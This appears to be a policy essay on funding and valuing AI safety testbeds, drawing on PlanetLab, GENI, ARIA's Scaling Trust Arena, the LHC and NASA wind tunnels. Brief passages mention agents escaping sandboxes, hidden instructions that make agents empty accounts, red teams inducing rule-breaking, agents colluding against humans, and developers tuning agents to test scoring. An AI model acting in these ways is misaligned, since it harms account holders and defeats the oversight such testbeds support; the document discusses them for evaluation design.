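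PlanetLab, a testbed of computers at universities and companies around the world, started small. About 30 researchers met in March 2002, and Systems Approach's *It's Been a Fun Ride* (2020) recalls that no funding agency attended. Intel offered to buy 100 machines. According to the project's own history, the first were running in June and all 100 by October, and several groups reported early experiences in December. People had been using the testbed for months when the US government's National Science Foundation announced a $4.5 million award in September 2003.

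*Experiences Building PlanetLab* (Peterson, Bavier and colleagues, 2006) explains that the builders had to open the testbed before they fully understood what it should be. They expected outside researchers to build new management services that would gradually take over from the central office. But the researchers wanted to replace only parts of the central system, and the office's role in keeping trust between hundreds of organisations proved hard to hand over, so the builders adapted the design.

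By 2006, 2,500 researchers were working on 600 projects on PlanetLab, including projects to distribute large files and detect network faults. Some of their services ran continuously for the public and handled tens of millions of requests a day. Systems Approach describes sudden surges of traffic, angry administrators and FBI subpoenas, which the researchers hadn't encountered in their own laboratories.

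The Global Environment for Network Innovations (GENI), which NSF intended to help researchers reinvent the internet, started with a much larger plan. In 2005, CRA's *NSF's New Networking Initiative in the News* reported an estimate of $300 million for the research and the facility, and the plan by Anderson and colleagues estimated the facility's cost at $367.4 million over five years. Freeman (2014), in *The Origins of GENI*, says the project was clearly motivated by smaller testbeds, including PlanetLab and Emulab, a University of Utah cluster that reproduces network conditions.

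NSF had made construction money for GENI conditional on completing several design stages and winning further approvals. According to Freeman, who had led NSF's computing directorate, NSF management refused the major funding in 2007. The project continued in smaller steps, and NSF wrote in an award summary that the work had "no pre-ordained outcome". USC Viterbi's *ISI rubs GENI Funding Lamp* (2008) reports a $12 million prototyping phase with 29 teams. To reach a useful size, the builders adapted equipment that campuses and network operators already had (GENI, 2012).

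| | PlanetLab | GENI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 100 machines from Intel | $367.4 million for 2009–2013 |
| Known funding | $4.5 million from NSF in 2003, plus donated machines and labour | About $57.6 million in five NSF awards, an incomplete total |
| Time to first use | Nine months from the first meeting to early users' reports | About six years from the start of the initiative to nationwide experiments |
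| Reported users | More than 9,000 researchers over its life | 9,000 people in research and education by 2017 |
| Closure | 2020 | 2023 |

The five awards run from NSF's *Establishing the GENI Project Office (GPO)* (2007) to *GENI Going Forward* (2015). Neither funding total includes all university and company contributions, so a cost per user calculated from either would be misleading.

The user numbers also combine teaching and research. Calvert's *NSF Investments in Systems Research Infrastructure* counts 330 papers, theses and book chapters with results from GENI, and 980 students who used it in one semester. In a 2020 survey by GENI, 80 per cent of respondents had used it for education and 40 per cent for research. Only 183 of more than 4,000 people completed the survey, so these shares may not be typical. Teaching is a benefit, but a funder that wanted only research results would have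 overestimated GENI's value by relying on its user count.

NSF's refusal limited its losses, and GENI still attracted thousands of users. Nobody knows what the $367.4 million version would have achieved. Freeman blames conflicting goals and changes of leadership for some of the lost progress. GENI's budget slides list operations among the costs the project had underestimated and call replacing old equipment a huge expense. PlanetLab started quickly because it had free machines and a community that already wanted the testbed. It shows that an unfinished testbed can attract users whose experience improves the design, but two cases can't prove that starting small is better.

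### A staged procedure

A funder can combine these lessons by releasing its money in stages. Before the first payment, it should write down which decision the results could change, whether it is measuring or searching, and what all the proposed projects have in common. The table shows one way to divide £1 million.

| Stage | Money | What it buys | Continue if | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
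| 1. Explore | £200,000 | Four small sandboxes or experiments with different premises | Tests find planted flaws with few false alarms, and outsiders can use them | Containment fails, or repeated runs disagree for no known reason |
| 2. Compare | £150,000 | A small live trial with the same cases as the sandboxes | The sandboxes predict which real cases go wrong | Most of the real failures never appear in the sandboxes |
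| 3. Expand | Up to £350,000 | More sandboxes, new premises or more live cases | A further result could still change the decision | New sandboxes add little, or one premise keeps failing |
| 4. Use | Up to £300,000 | A larger live trial, or a tool fit for real use | A bank commits staff and part of the cost, and supervision can limit the harm | Nobody will adopt the tool, or mistakes would be hard to reverse |

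In the second stage, the funder should pair the cases rather than try to calculate T from a single difference between the sandbox average and the live result. With four sandboxes and a live trial this small, the typical difference would be about 14 percentage points if T were 9 and 15 if T were 36, which are too close to tell apart given chance variation. Pairing gives better information, especially if researchers find out why each result differed. For example, if the agent paid a fraudster after a persuasive phone call, they can check whether any sandbox includes phone calls.

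If the sandboxes leave out some known causes of a failure, the third stage could add them to one sandbox and see whether the failure appears. This may cost less than a larger live trial, and other researchers can reuse the result. If the sandboxes already include all the known causes and still miss real failures, the money should go to live cases.

Repeating similar work eventually adds little in either kind of project. If S is 100, a fifth sandbox reduces the separate part of the error variance from 25 to 20, but a twentieth reduces it only from 5.3 to 5. When the funder is searching for a method, five failures under one premise would be a good reason to try a different premise, but the funder should first check that bad software or a faulty test didn't cause the failures.

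The fourth stage is optional. A funder that wanted a failure rate may already have a good enough answer and can spend the remaining money elsewhere. An estimate of the testbed's worth should include the value of being able to do this.

The funder should also pay for an orderly shutdown at whatever stage the project ends, including saving the records and checking that everything has stopped. In January 2018, operators officially retired a content delivery service on ViCCI, a successor to PlanetLab. In September 2019, someone found the service still running on two machines and delivering files to users. A forgotten AI agent with working credentials could be much more dangerous.

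### Where staging fails

Some projects produce useful results only at large scale. For example, a small first stage would miss a price collapse that appears only among hundreds of invoice agents, and the funder might cancel the project as a result. The first stage should instead test the parts that the large version needs, such as the cheap model that stands in for an expensive one. The funder has to accept that it will learn about the collapse only after spending most of the money.

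Staging can also be too slow. Four stages of four months each would take 16 months, longer than the 14 or so that AI systems took to master FrontierMath Tier 4. Running the first two stages at the same time would save four months, but the funder might pay for a live comparison before learning that the sandboxes are broken. The funder could also shorten the reviews. Engineers may leave if they must wait two months to learn whether they still have jobs, so a review should end before the previous payment runs out.

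Early funding conditions favour projects that produce quick results. A team with a 10 per cent chance of a major discovery will usually have nothing to show after four months, while a team that copies an existing sandbox will have a working demonstration. Weitzman's rule suggests that the riskier project may be worth trying first. The funder could judge it at first by whether the team has tested its main premise, and expect a finished product only later.

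Small live trials can't rule out rare disasters. If 500 supervised payments cause no serious loss, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as about six in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A bank that handles a million payments a year couldn't accept that rate. It would need technical limits on what the agent can pay, and evidence that those limits work, before giving the agent more authority.

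By the third stage, the builders have jobs to protect and the funder may have announced the project as a success, so neither may want to stop it. The funder should publish the stopping conditions before the first payment and let someone with no stake in later funding decide whether the project has met them.

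## Benefits that arrive before a testbed is first used

A funder that cancels a testbed before it opens may still get something for its money. If the mock bank never opened, for example, the bank would still have its list of forbidden payments. But builders have a reason to exaggerate such benefits, especially when a project is late, so a funder needs a strict definition of them and a way to check builders' claims.

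A testbed is first used when somebody runs an AI system in it to learn how the system behaves, and this section covers benefits that arrive before then. Builders who send a payment by hand to see whether the mock bank's ledger records it are still building. If they let the invoice agent handle ten invoices and discover that it pays a duplicate, they are already using the testbed, even if it is half finished and closed to outsiders, and what they learn is a benefit of a pilot run. By this definition, the early experiments on PlanetLab also counted as use, although they came months before its main grant.

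The benefit also has to be one that would not have happened without the testbed. If the bank's auditors were going to demand a list of forbidden payments within a year anyway, building the testbed only got the list written sooner.

### Six ways to gain early

Writing a scoring program forces people to decide what a safety claim means. Suppose the bank promises that its agent never pays a suspicious invoice. The programmer needs to know whether an invoice is suspicious when a long-standing supplier gives a new account number from its usual email address. The fraud team may think so and the customer service team may not, a disagreement nobody noticed until the program had to be written. To check for this benefit, a funder could ask two employees to label the same 50 invoices before and after the bank specifies what counts as suspicious. If they agree on 35 at first and 47 afterwards, the claim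 has become clearer. A good manual for the clerks might have had the same effect, so the funder should compare the result with that of a bank that only wrote a manual.

Other people may be able to use parts of the testbed before it opens. For example, the bank's software engineers could try out a new accounting program on the mock payment service. Download counts are poor evidence of such use, because people download plenty of software that they never run. Better evidence would be that another team had built the component into its own work and kept it there. Even then, if the team could have written a substitute in two weeks, the testbed has saved it only that much time.

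The engineers who build a testbed also learn from the work. One who learns to measure a sandbox's network access might later find an open connection in another of the bank's systems, which is a benefit the bank can point to. However, engineers learn on almost any project, and she might have learned as much by working on the bank's real defences. The bank also loses her knowledge if she resigns.

When several research groups plan a testbed together, they may agree on shared tasks. If five groups settle on one definition of invoice fraud, they can compare results from their own sandboxes even if the shared one never opens. Dropping their old tasks is better evidence that groups have agreed than attending a workshop. A popular benchmark might have led them to adopt common tasks anyway. They may also agree on a definition that omits something important, such as telephone fraud, which all of them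 would then neglect.

Announcing a test can lead developers to prepare for it. A company that sells payment agents might add a spending limit when it hears that a public test will check for one. If the announcement prompted the limit, the company should have added it after hearing of the test, and earlier than similar companies that don't plan to enter. A recent fraud or a demanding customer could also have prompted it.

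Finally, a finished testbed can help a team respond quickly to an emergency. Suppose attackers start using a new kind of hidden instruction to make AI agents empty companies' accounts. A team with a working mock bank could begin testing agents the next morning, while a team with nothing might need three months. This readiness has some value before any test is run, even if the emergency never comes. A funder can check it by describing an unfamiliar attack without warning and timing how long the team takes to get everything ready to run. A testbed that nobody has maintained for six months may well fail this drill. Even a well-maintained one adds little readiness if three other laboratories could respond as fast.

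### What can go wrong before opening

Money reserved for a testbed can't pay for anything else. If a funder sets aside $1 million for a mock bank that opens a year late, the researchers the funder turned down have lost a year of work, even if the builders have spent little.

Announcing a well-funded testbed can also lead smaller teams to abandon their own. This avoids duplication, but if the large testbed doesn't open on time, the field is left with neither. Abandoned plans are hard to detect because they leave few records. A funder could ask applicants which plans they have dropped, or find out whether other funders received fewer proposals for similar testbeds after the announcement.

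False reassurance is probably the harm that matters most for safety. A manager might approve the invoice agent because it is "going into the testbed in the spring", before anyone has tested it. The agent's developer might postpone its own tests because a free one is coming. Minutes of the approval meeting would show whether this had happened. A funder can reduce the risk by requiring developers to test their systems some other way while they wait.

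### How people act when they expect a test

Economists call a change in behaviour before an expected event an *anticipation effect*. People have to hear about the event, believe that it will happen, and gain more by acting now than by waiting. A team deciding whether to prepare for a contest before it opens should do so if

p × G > c,

where p is the chance that the contest opens on time, G is what the team gains by being ready on the first day, and c is the extra cost of starting now. Suppose early work would raise a team's chance of winning a £1 million prize by 5 percentage points, so that G is £50,000, and that starting now costs £40,000. A team that is 90 per cent sure of the opening date expects to gain £45,000 and starts work. If a postponement reduces its confidence to 60 per cent, the expected gain falls to £30,000 and the team waits. An unreliable date can therefore undo the effect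 of a generous prize.

People don't always prepare for a test as the organiser hoped. Figlio and Winicki (2005), in *Food for Thought*, found that Virginia schools at risk of penalties for poor results served lunches with more calories on test days. The extra calories might have raised scores without the pupils learning any more. Similarly, a developer could tune an agent to the announced scoring rules without making it safer, and the risk is greater if the tasks leak.

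An expected rule can even cause the damage it is meant to prevent. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) found that North Carolina forest owners whose land was close to colonies of a protected woodpecker cut their trees earlier, apparently to keep the bird from settling there and bringing restrictions. Similarly, an AI company that expected to do badly in a test might rush its product to market before the test.

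An improvement just before a testbed opens doesn't prove that people were anticipating the testbed. Ashenfelter (1978), in *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings*, found that trainees' earnings fell in the year before their training. The usual explanation is that people sign up for training after they have lost work. Similarly, the companies that register first for a security test may be those that have just suffered a fraud. They would have improved their agents anyway, and the improvement would appear just before the test opened.

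Ignoring anticipation can lead evaluators to underestimate an effect. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, examined how changes to American injury law affected doctors. The estimated effect was about twice as large when they treated changes in the data from before the laws took effect as anticipation. Evaluators could likewise underestimate a testbed's benefits if they measured progress only from opening day, because the announcement might already have improved the agents that arrived that day.

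### The plan for ARIA's Arena

The Scaling Trust Arena is a useful case because ARIA has published detailed plans for it and its opening has been delayed. It belongs to a £49.8 million programme that funds tools and research to help AI agents deal securely with other agents they have no reason to trust. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), dated 25 March, set aside about £10 million over three years for a partner to build and run the Arena. Any benefit to safety research is partly a by-product. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), in its answers to applicants' questions, describes the programme as "not an AI safety programme" and says that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

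In an Arena challenge, several agents interact live. Each has a task and some security rules, such as keeping its owner's data private. Ordinary entrants earn points for completing the task and for obeying the rules. Red teams enter only to make other agents break their rules. ARIA plans to enter its own basic agent and basic red team as baselines for comparing other entrants. The Arena will also offer benchmarks that anyone can download and run without other agents.

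ARIA plans to chart usefulness and security separately, so an agent that keeps its owner's secrets by never communicating doesn't look like a success. Secondary measures would cover the cost of completing a task and performance across different challenges.

The tentative plan was to divide £250,000 among the active challenges each quarter and award a £1 million grand prize each season. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (February 2026) gives an initial prize pool of £8 million and describes a phase with a season every quarter. At that rate, the prizes would cost £1.25 million a quarter and the pool would last just over six quarters.

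Prizes this large give people a reason to attack the Arena. ARIA asked bidders how they would handle agents that break out of their sandboxes, entrants who create fake identities to distort the leaderboard, theft of other teams' strategies or code, and attempts to overload the system. It also said it might share liability with the partner, or offer some other legal protection, if an entrant's malicious code caused harm.

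A Safety Oversight Committee would give independent opinions on matters such as the disclosure of security flaws and challenges that might teach agents dangerous skills. The February version of ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), had instead proposed a Challenge Oversight Board, with members from academia, industry and civil society, to adjudicate changes to the rules. An adjudicator can overrule the organiser, but a body that gives opinions may not be able to, and this difference would matter to entrants competing for £1 million.

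### The missed opening date

In February, ARIA expected the Arena to be live by the last quarter of 2026. The March plan allowed two months for a prototype, then scheduled a public test version for July to September and the production launch for October. ARIA's current *Scaling Trust* programme page gives a date of early 2027, at least a few months later than planned, and names Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design as the builders.

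The design has also become more ambitious, or at least more definite. In March, ARIA imagined a digital Arena first, followed by simulations and then robotics hardware. It now describes a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. This would make the Arena a testbed and partly a live trial. The change might explain some of the delay, although ARIA gives no reason on the page.

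The delay matters because ARIA had made other work depend on the Arena. ARIA said the proof of feasibility for the tools it funds would be their use and performance in the Arena. Tool projects last between three months and a year, and ARIA planned to sign the first contracts by 12 June 2026. A six-month project that started then would end in mid-December, before the Arena opens.

The team would then have the open-source tool that the grant requires, but nobody would have tested it in the way ARIA intended. Other developers might adopt it because they trust ARIA's name. ARIA's thesis warns that early versions of these agents could leak information if many people used them, and that agents taught cryptography might collude against humans. Hiring a red team to run an interim test would reduce the risk of false reassurance, and the test could happen before a building full of machines is ready.

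The delay also ties up money. ARIA pays its building partner in arrears for time and materials, so it pays out the £10 million only after work is done. But it can't award the £8 million in Arena prizes until there is a contest, and that money would fund 26 of the programme's exploratory research projects at the maximum of £300,000 each.

### What existed before the Arena opened

ARIA held a workshop in October 2025 and then funded short projects to help it design the *Scaling Trust* programme. The programme's discovery page lists 14 completed projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives a limit of £20,000 per project, so the 14 projects together cost at most £280,000.

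The table lists these projects and the other things that existed before the opening. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened if ARIA had run the same programme without an Arena.

| What existed | What is known about it | Did the Arena cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short discovery projects | 14 completed, some of them on Arena design | Only those on Arena design |
| Demonstration version | Made by ARIA's own team for illustration | Yes, but running agents in it was early use |
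| Specification | Initial version published for comment | Yes |
| Open-source tools | Grants of £200,000 to £2 million, tied to Arena results | Partly |
| Fundamental research | Grants of £100,000 to £3 million, judged case by case | Probably very little |
| Interested teams | Registration open, with no number on the programme page | Yes, but registering commits a team to nothing |

The discovery projects show why the causes are hard to separate. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one in which researchers studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and keep to their own rules for an interaction. This would help anyone building a market of agents, even if the Arena never opened. But ARIA might have paid for it even without planning an Arena, because the question is central to the programme. Another project, on molecular memory, needs an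 Arena even less.

The specification exists because of the Arena, but its benefit depends on what people discovered by writing it. AgentDojo, which ARIA lists among related efforts, had already separated usefulness from security, so that idea was not new. The record that an agent gives its owner after dealing with other agents is a better candidate for a discovery. When ARIA invited proposals for tools to produce such records, it had not yet defined their format and thought that several might be needed. If the Arena's designers now settle on one format, and companies use it in their own products before the Arena opens, that would be a clear benefit before first use.

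Before hiring anyone, ARIA also built an early version of the Arena in-house to understand the requirements. Only what the team learned while building it counts as a benefit before first use, so lessons from watching agents compete in it are excluded. A funder reading a progress report would struggle to separate the two unless the team had kept dated notes.

Some components were older than the project. According to a profile by AI Engineer, Andon Labs already had Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which rival shopkeeper agents are scored separately. If the new Arena reuses that code, the older project should get the credit for it. ARIA's starting position is that everything written specially for the Arena should be open source, so anyone could look for the new code in other projects.

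### How far the Arena shaped the tools

The tools are the most promising evidence that the Arena had an effect before it opened. ARIA will judge each tool by its rank on the Arena's leaderboard, whether adding it improves an agent's scores, and how fast it improves each quarter. Teams that know this have a reason to make their tools work with many kinds of agent and to expect attacks from the start. ARIA doesn't use these measures for researchers in the fundamental track, because it agrees separate milestones with each project.

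But the tool teams also received grants, and would probably have built some secure tools with that money even without the Arena. The Arena's contribution is the difference between the tools they built and those they would have built with the same grants and an ordinary test at the end. ARIA can arrange other tests, since its neighbouring programme, described in *Safeguarded AI*, invited proposals for adversarial evaluation of security-critical software without an arena.

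Later grants will provide less evidence about preparation, because the teams that receive them will have little time before the testbed opens in early 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that a rolling call for more tools and research opened on 4 September 2026, with decisions on the first batch due on 30 November.

The announcement doesn't seem to have deterred every competitor. As Salivio (2026) reported in *Sentient unveils Arena to stress-test autonomous AI agents*, an open-source AI laboratory launched a test environment for business agents on 2 March, three weeks after ARIA's first call. RegenHub's *A public arena for AI coordination* advertised a contest for June with a $40,000 prize pool, small by ARIA's standards. The $10 million call from Google DeepMind and its partners, also in June, invited proposals for new testbeds. This is weak evidence, because the first two projects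 may have been too far advanced to stop, and these examples leave out any projects that the announcement did deter.

The delay can be used to estimate the Arena's influence on the tool teams. If they were working towards the opening date, they should have changed their plans when it moved, while the research teams should have carried on much as before. Suppose the tool teams ran an average of 20 security tests a month before they heard of the delay and 12 afterwards, while the research teams went from 10 to 9. Subtracting the research teams' fall of 1 from the tool teams' fall of 8 suggests that the October date had been responsible for about 7 tests a month. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the delay, which is doubtful because they do different work. The assumption would be more believable if both had followed similar trends for several months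 beforehand.

ARIA could collect better evidence before the Arena opens by asking registered teams to deposit a dated copy of their agent every month, then running all the copies in the finished Arena. If the agents had become more secure month by month, they would have improved before the Arena was first used. Copies of similar agents from teams that never meant to compete would show how much of that improvement was happening among agents generally. ARIA would also need to save the version of the language model inside each agent, or it might credit the Arena with improvements that came from a supplier's better model.

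## How to put a figure on a testbed's value

A funder that has measured a testbed's early benefits still has to weigh them against the testbed's cost and possible later results. Economists compare these by putting a monetary value on each and multiplying it by its probability. The sums and probabilities in the examples about the bank are illustrative.

### What a test result is worth

Suppose the bank has to decide whether to release its invoice agent. Releasing it would earn the bank £10 million if the agent is safe and lose it £40 million if the agent is unsafe. The bank estimates a 15 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Holding the agent back gains and loses nothing. Without a test, release is worth 0.85 × £10m − 0.15 × £40m = £2.5m on average, so the bank should release it.

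Now suppose the mock bank offers a test that detects 80 per cent of unsafe agents and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones, rates that researchers can estimate with planted flaws. If the bank releases the agent only when it passes, the decision is worth

0.85 × 0.9 × £10m − 0.15 × 0.2 × £40m = £6.45m.

The test is therefore worth £6.45m − £2.5m = £3.95m, and the bank shouldn't pay more than that for it. The same figure comes from taking the losses that the test prevents and subtracting the gains that false alarms destroy:

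value of the test = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × G,

where p is the chance that the agent is unsafe, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, L the loss from an unsafe agent and G the gain from a safe one. This version of the formula applies when the bank would otherwise release the agent. With a detection rate of 30 per cent, the test is worth only £0.95m. If the rate is below about 14 per cent, false alarms cost more than the test saves, and the bank should ignore it.

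The value also depends on what the bank believed beforehand, as the next table shows.

| Chance that the agent is unsafe | Best choice without a test | Value of the test at 80% detection | Value at 30% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release, worth £9.5m | £0 | £0 |
| 5% | Release, worth £7.5m | £0.65m | £0 |
| 15% | Release, worth £2.5m | £3.95m | £0.95m |
| 20% | Either, worth £0 | £5.6m | £1.6m |
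| 30% | Keep back, worth £0 | £3.9m | £0 |
| 50% | Keep back, worth £0 | £0.5m | £0 |

The test is worth most at 20 per cent, where the bank has no reason to prefer either choice. At 1 per cent, even an agent that fails the test has only a 7.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, so the bank would release it anyway.

### When a result changes nothing

Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that evaluation has no value if nobody can respond to what it finds. They also show that a finding is worthless when the best repair is the same whatever the finding. For example, if the bank could make any agent safe for £1m, it should repair every agent and gain £9m each time, so the £3.95m test would be worth nothing.

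A test can also be worthless because whoever decides on the release bears little of the loss. Suppose customers and other banks would bear £35m of the £40m loss, and the bank only £5m. An agent that fails the test has a 59 per cent chance of being unsafe, but releasing it would still earn the bank about £1.2m on average. The test would prevent no harm unless a regulator or a contract could stop the release. A funder should therefore ask who can act on a testbed's results before asking how accurate those results will be.

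Even a decision-maker with the right incentives may misuse the result. The calculation gives an upper limit on the test's value because it assumes optimal use, as does the formal definition in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). If the bank's managers ignored half of the alarms at random, the test would be worth about £1.98m instead of £3.95m.

The value of a new testbed also depends on the tests people already have. A second test with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the total from £3.95m to only about £4.15m, because the extra false alarms would cancel most of the gain from extra detections. But if ten similar banks each faced this decision and could use the same result, the first test might be worth ten times as much for little extra cost.

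Results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants, using 2,611 interviews that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even between recorded updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they saw around an update. They call the five-week estimate imprecise because it rests on a few abrupt changes. The estimate applies to one agent, but a bank that tests in March and releases in June has the same problem.

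When the measurement is precise enough for drift to be the main source of uncertainty, their model gives the best interval between tests as

h = √(2c/g),

where c is the cost of a test and g is how much the expected weekly loss from outdated information grows each week. If a test costs £20,000 and the loss grows by £400 a week, the bank should test every ten weeks. If the agent drifted four times as fast, it should test every five.

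### Adding the option to stop and the early benefits

Suppose a new testbed costs £2m, has a 70 per cent chance of becoming usable, and is worth £3m if it does. That is about what the release test would be worth with a detection rate of 64 per cent. A funder that commits all the money at the start can expect

0.7 × £3m − £2m = £0.1m.

If the first £0.5m of work reveals whether the testbed will be usable, the funder can stop there and keep the other £1.5m. The project is then worth

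0.7 × (£3m − £1.5m) − £0.5m = £0.55m.

The option to stop is worth the difference, £0.45m. It is worth more for riskier projects. With a 50 per cent chance of success, committing all the money would lose £0.5m on average, while the staged version would still gain £0.25m.

The result of a first stage is rarely certain. If it were wrong one time in five, the 70 per cent project would be worth £0.25m. The option to stop is worth nothing if the funder would be too embarrassed to use it.

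The builders might also claim £0.9m of benefits from before the testbed is first used. The funder should subtract any benefits that would have occurred without the testbed.

| Early benefit | Claimed | Would have happened anyway | Added by the testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules on forbidden payments | £0.2m | £0.1m | £0.1m |
| Parts of the mock bank reused elsewhere | £0.3m | £0.2m | £0.1m |
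| Engineers' new skills | £0.4m | £0.3m | £0.1m |
| Total | £0.9m | £0.6m | £0.3m |

If all these benefits arrive during the first stage, they raise the value of the staged project from £0.55m to £0.85m. Benefits that arrive only in the second stage should count at 70 per cent of their value, because the funder may have stopped by then.

It is easy to double count benefits. The £0.55m already includes the option to stop, so adding £0.45m for "option value" would count it twice. Early improvements in safety are harder to handle, because they reduce the value of the later test. Suppose the announcement leads the agent's developer to add a spending limit, which cuts the chance that the agent is unsafe from 15 to 10 per cent. Releasing the agent without a test is then worth £5m, a gain of £2.5m. But the test is now less likely to find a flaw, so its value falls from £3.95m to £2.3m. The announcement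 and the test together add £4.8m, not the £6.45m a funder would get by adding £2.5m to the original £3.95m.

### How economists valued the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN, took from 1993 to 2008 to build. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, estimated its costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025, so their totals include what young researchers and suppliers learned during construction. They expressed everything in 2013 euros and discounted later sums by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the £0.1m gain from committing the £2m all at once would disappear if the £3m arrived two years after the costs.

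| Benefit of the collider | Estimated value | How the economists valued it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of young researchers | €5.5bn | Higher salaries over a 40-year career |
| Suppliers' learning and free software | About €5.3bn | Profits from other customers, and the cost of equivalent software |
| Knowledge as a public good | €3.2bn | What people said they would pay for discoveries |
| Visits, news and other cultural benefits | €2.1bn | Travel costs and time spent |
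| Scientific papers | €0.3bn | The time other scientists spent writing papers that built on the collider's |
| Total | €16.4bn | |

The costs came to €13.5bn, which left an expected net benefit of €2.9bn.

The training figure covers about 36,800 students and early-career researchers. Florio and colleagues attributed to the collider 30 per cent of the young researchers who came to CERN from 1993 to 1998, and the share rose to 85 per cent from 2008. Former trainees who now had jobs said the experience had raised their pay by 9.3 per cent on average. The team added 2.5 points because some trainees had moved into better-paid industries, and applied the total of 11.8 per cent to typical salaries, which gave about €149,000 per person.

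The same method can check a smaller claim, the builders' figure of £0.4m for new skills. At a premium of 11.8 per cent on a salary of £60,000, four engineers who built the mock bank would earn about £142,000 more between them over five years. To reach £0.4m, the premium would have to be almost three times as large.

To value suppliers' learning, Florio and colleagues graded a sample of 300 orders by technical difficulty, with help from CERN's experts. Earlier surveys of suppliers suggested that each euro of high-technology orders led to about three euros of extra sales to other customers. With a profit margin of 13.1 per cent, a €1m high-technology order would produce about €393,000 of extra profit. Profit on the CERN contract doesn't count, because it is part of the collider's cost. Free software accounted for about 62 per cent of the combined figure for suppliers and software.

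Many of these inputs were uncertain, so Florio and colleagues gave 19 of them a range of possible values, such as 1.4 to 4.2 for the sales ratio, and a probability for each part of the range. A computer then drew a value for every input and calculated the net benefit, repeating this 10,000 times. Fewer than 9 per cent of the draws produced a loss.

That percentage is only as reliable as the ranges and the methods behind them. For example, the €3.2bn for knowledge comes from a survey of 1,027 university students in four countries, who could choose to pay nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year. Without that €3.2bn, the collider would have an expected loss of about €0.3bn. Halving the benefit from training instead would reduce the expected gain to about €0.15bn.

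The salary premium is also a doubtful measure of training. Florio and colleagues did not compare collider researchers with similar researchers who had not worked on the collider, and the people CERN selects might have earned more anyway. Part of the higher salary may also reflect the prestige of having CERN on a CV, which benefits the researcher more than society.

In *Some remarks concerning the cost/benefit analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, Schopper (2016), a former director general of CERN, accepts that the LHC's net value is positive but thinks it is very uncertain. He argues that the main product, basic knowledge, is hard to price and that the collider is hard to separate from the rest of the laboratory. He still finds the partial results on education and technology transfer useful. A funder could follow his advice and report a testbed's training benefits separately instead of relying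 on one total.

Florio and colleagues set the option value of unpredictable discoveries at zero because nobody could estimate it, and noted that some economists treat such value as an information issue instead of a benefit to add. Setting it at zero probably makes their total too low. They also left out major accidents and the cost of dismantling the machine, which makes the total too high. An Italian re-examination, *La Cost-Benefit Analysis delle grandi infrastrutture*, argues that the size of such risks can't be known until they occur. For an AI testbed, leaving out accidents would be a serious mistake, since a containment failure could cost more than the testbed.

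According to Symmetry's *The value of basic research*, the biggest difficulty in this kind of analysis is usually the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the facility. To address this for an upgrade of the collider, *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2022) compared the upgrade with continuing to run the existing machine until it could discover little more, and counted only the differences in cost and benefit.

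The estimated benefits were 1.8 times the costs. In a separate simulation, the upgraded programme had a 94 per cent chance of a positive result, or 80 per cent if costs were 11 per cent higher than planned. However, the plausible range for suppliers' benefits extended almost to zero, and the simulation excluded losses by suppliers, which favours the project. The value of an AI testbed depends even more on what would happen without it, because its engineers could easily find other work and its users may have other tests.

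### What an idle facility is worth

The collider study estimates the value of a machine that thousands of people use, whereas a testbed may sit idle for months between important models or emergencies. A funder could mistake this idleness for failure.

NASA faced the question of what its wind tunnels and engine test sites were worth. RAND's *Do NASA's Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* (2004) found that the country needed 29 of the 31 main facilities, even though about a third of them were underused. Simulation could not yet replace them, partly because improving it required precise tests in real tunnels. AI researchers similarly need some realistic tests to check the results of cheaper ones.

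NASA expected each facility to recover its full cost by charging users a price based on average cost. This is risky when demand varies. If a testbed costs £300,000 a year to keep open, 30 users would pay £10,000 each, but ten would pay £30,000 each, and the higher price might drive some of them away. RAND warned that needed facilities could collapse financially and recommended that NASA share the cost of keeping them open. Running the facilities cost about $130 million a year, less than 0.5 per cent of the $32–58 billion that the United States spent annually on aerospace research, development and testing. This comparison shows that the facilities were affordable, but it doesn't measure how useful they were.

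SpaceNews reported that NASA closed one of the world's largest wind tunnels in October 2003 under budget pressure, after testing parachutes there for two Mars rovers earlier that year. The US Air Force later agreed to lease the tunnel and planned to spend roughly $20 million on it, in time for NASA to test parachutes for another Mars mission. Some of that money was to prepare the tunnel for helicopter tests, so not all of the $20 million can be counted as a cost of the closure.

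A follow-up, *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs* (Anton, Raman and colleagues, 2009), found that use varied greatly from year to year although the long-term need continued. It also removed two of the 29 facilities from the list because the need for them had dwindled. A year of low use is therefore weak evidence that a facility is worthless, but a funder should still review the need from time to time.

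A funder can estimate the value of keeping a testbed ready by comparing its upkeep with the expected cost of delay. Suppose banks would lose £4m in an emergency during the three months it takes to build a new mock bank. Keeping the existing one ready costs £100,000 a year and avoids the delay. Storing its code and records costs £10,000 a year and cuts the delay to one month. The table adds upkeep to expected losses and leaves out the cost of rebuilding.

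| Plan | Yearly cost if the chance of an emergency is 2% | If it is 5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it ready | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Store it | £37,000 | £77,000 | £143,000 |
| Abandon it | £80,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 |

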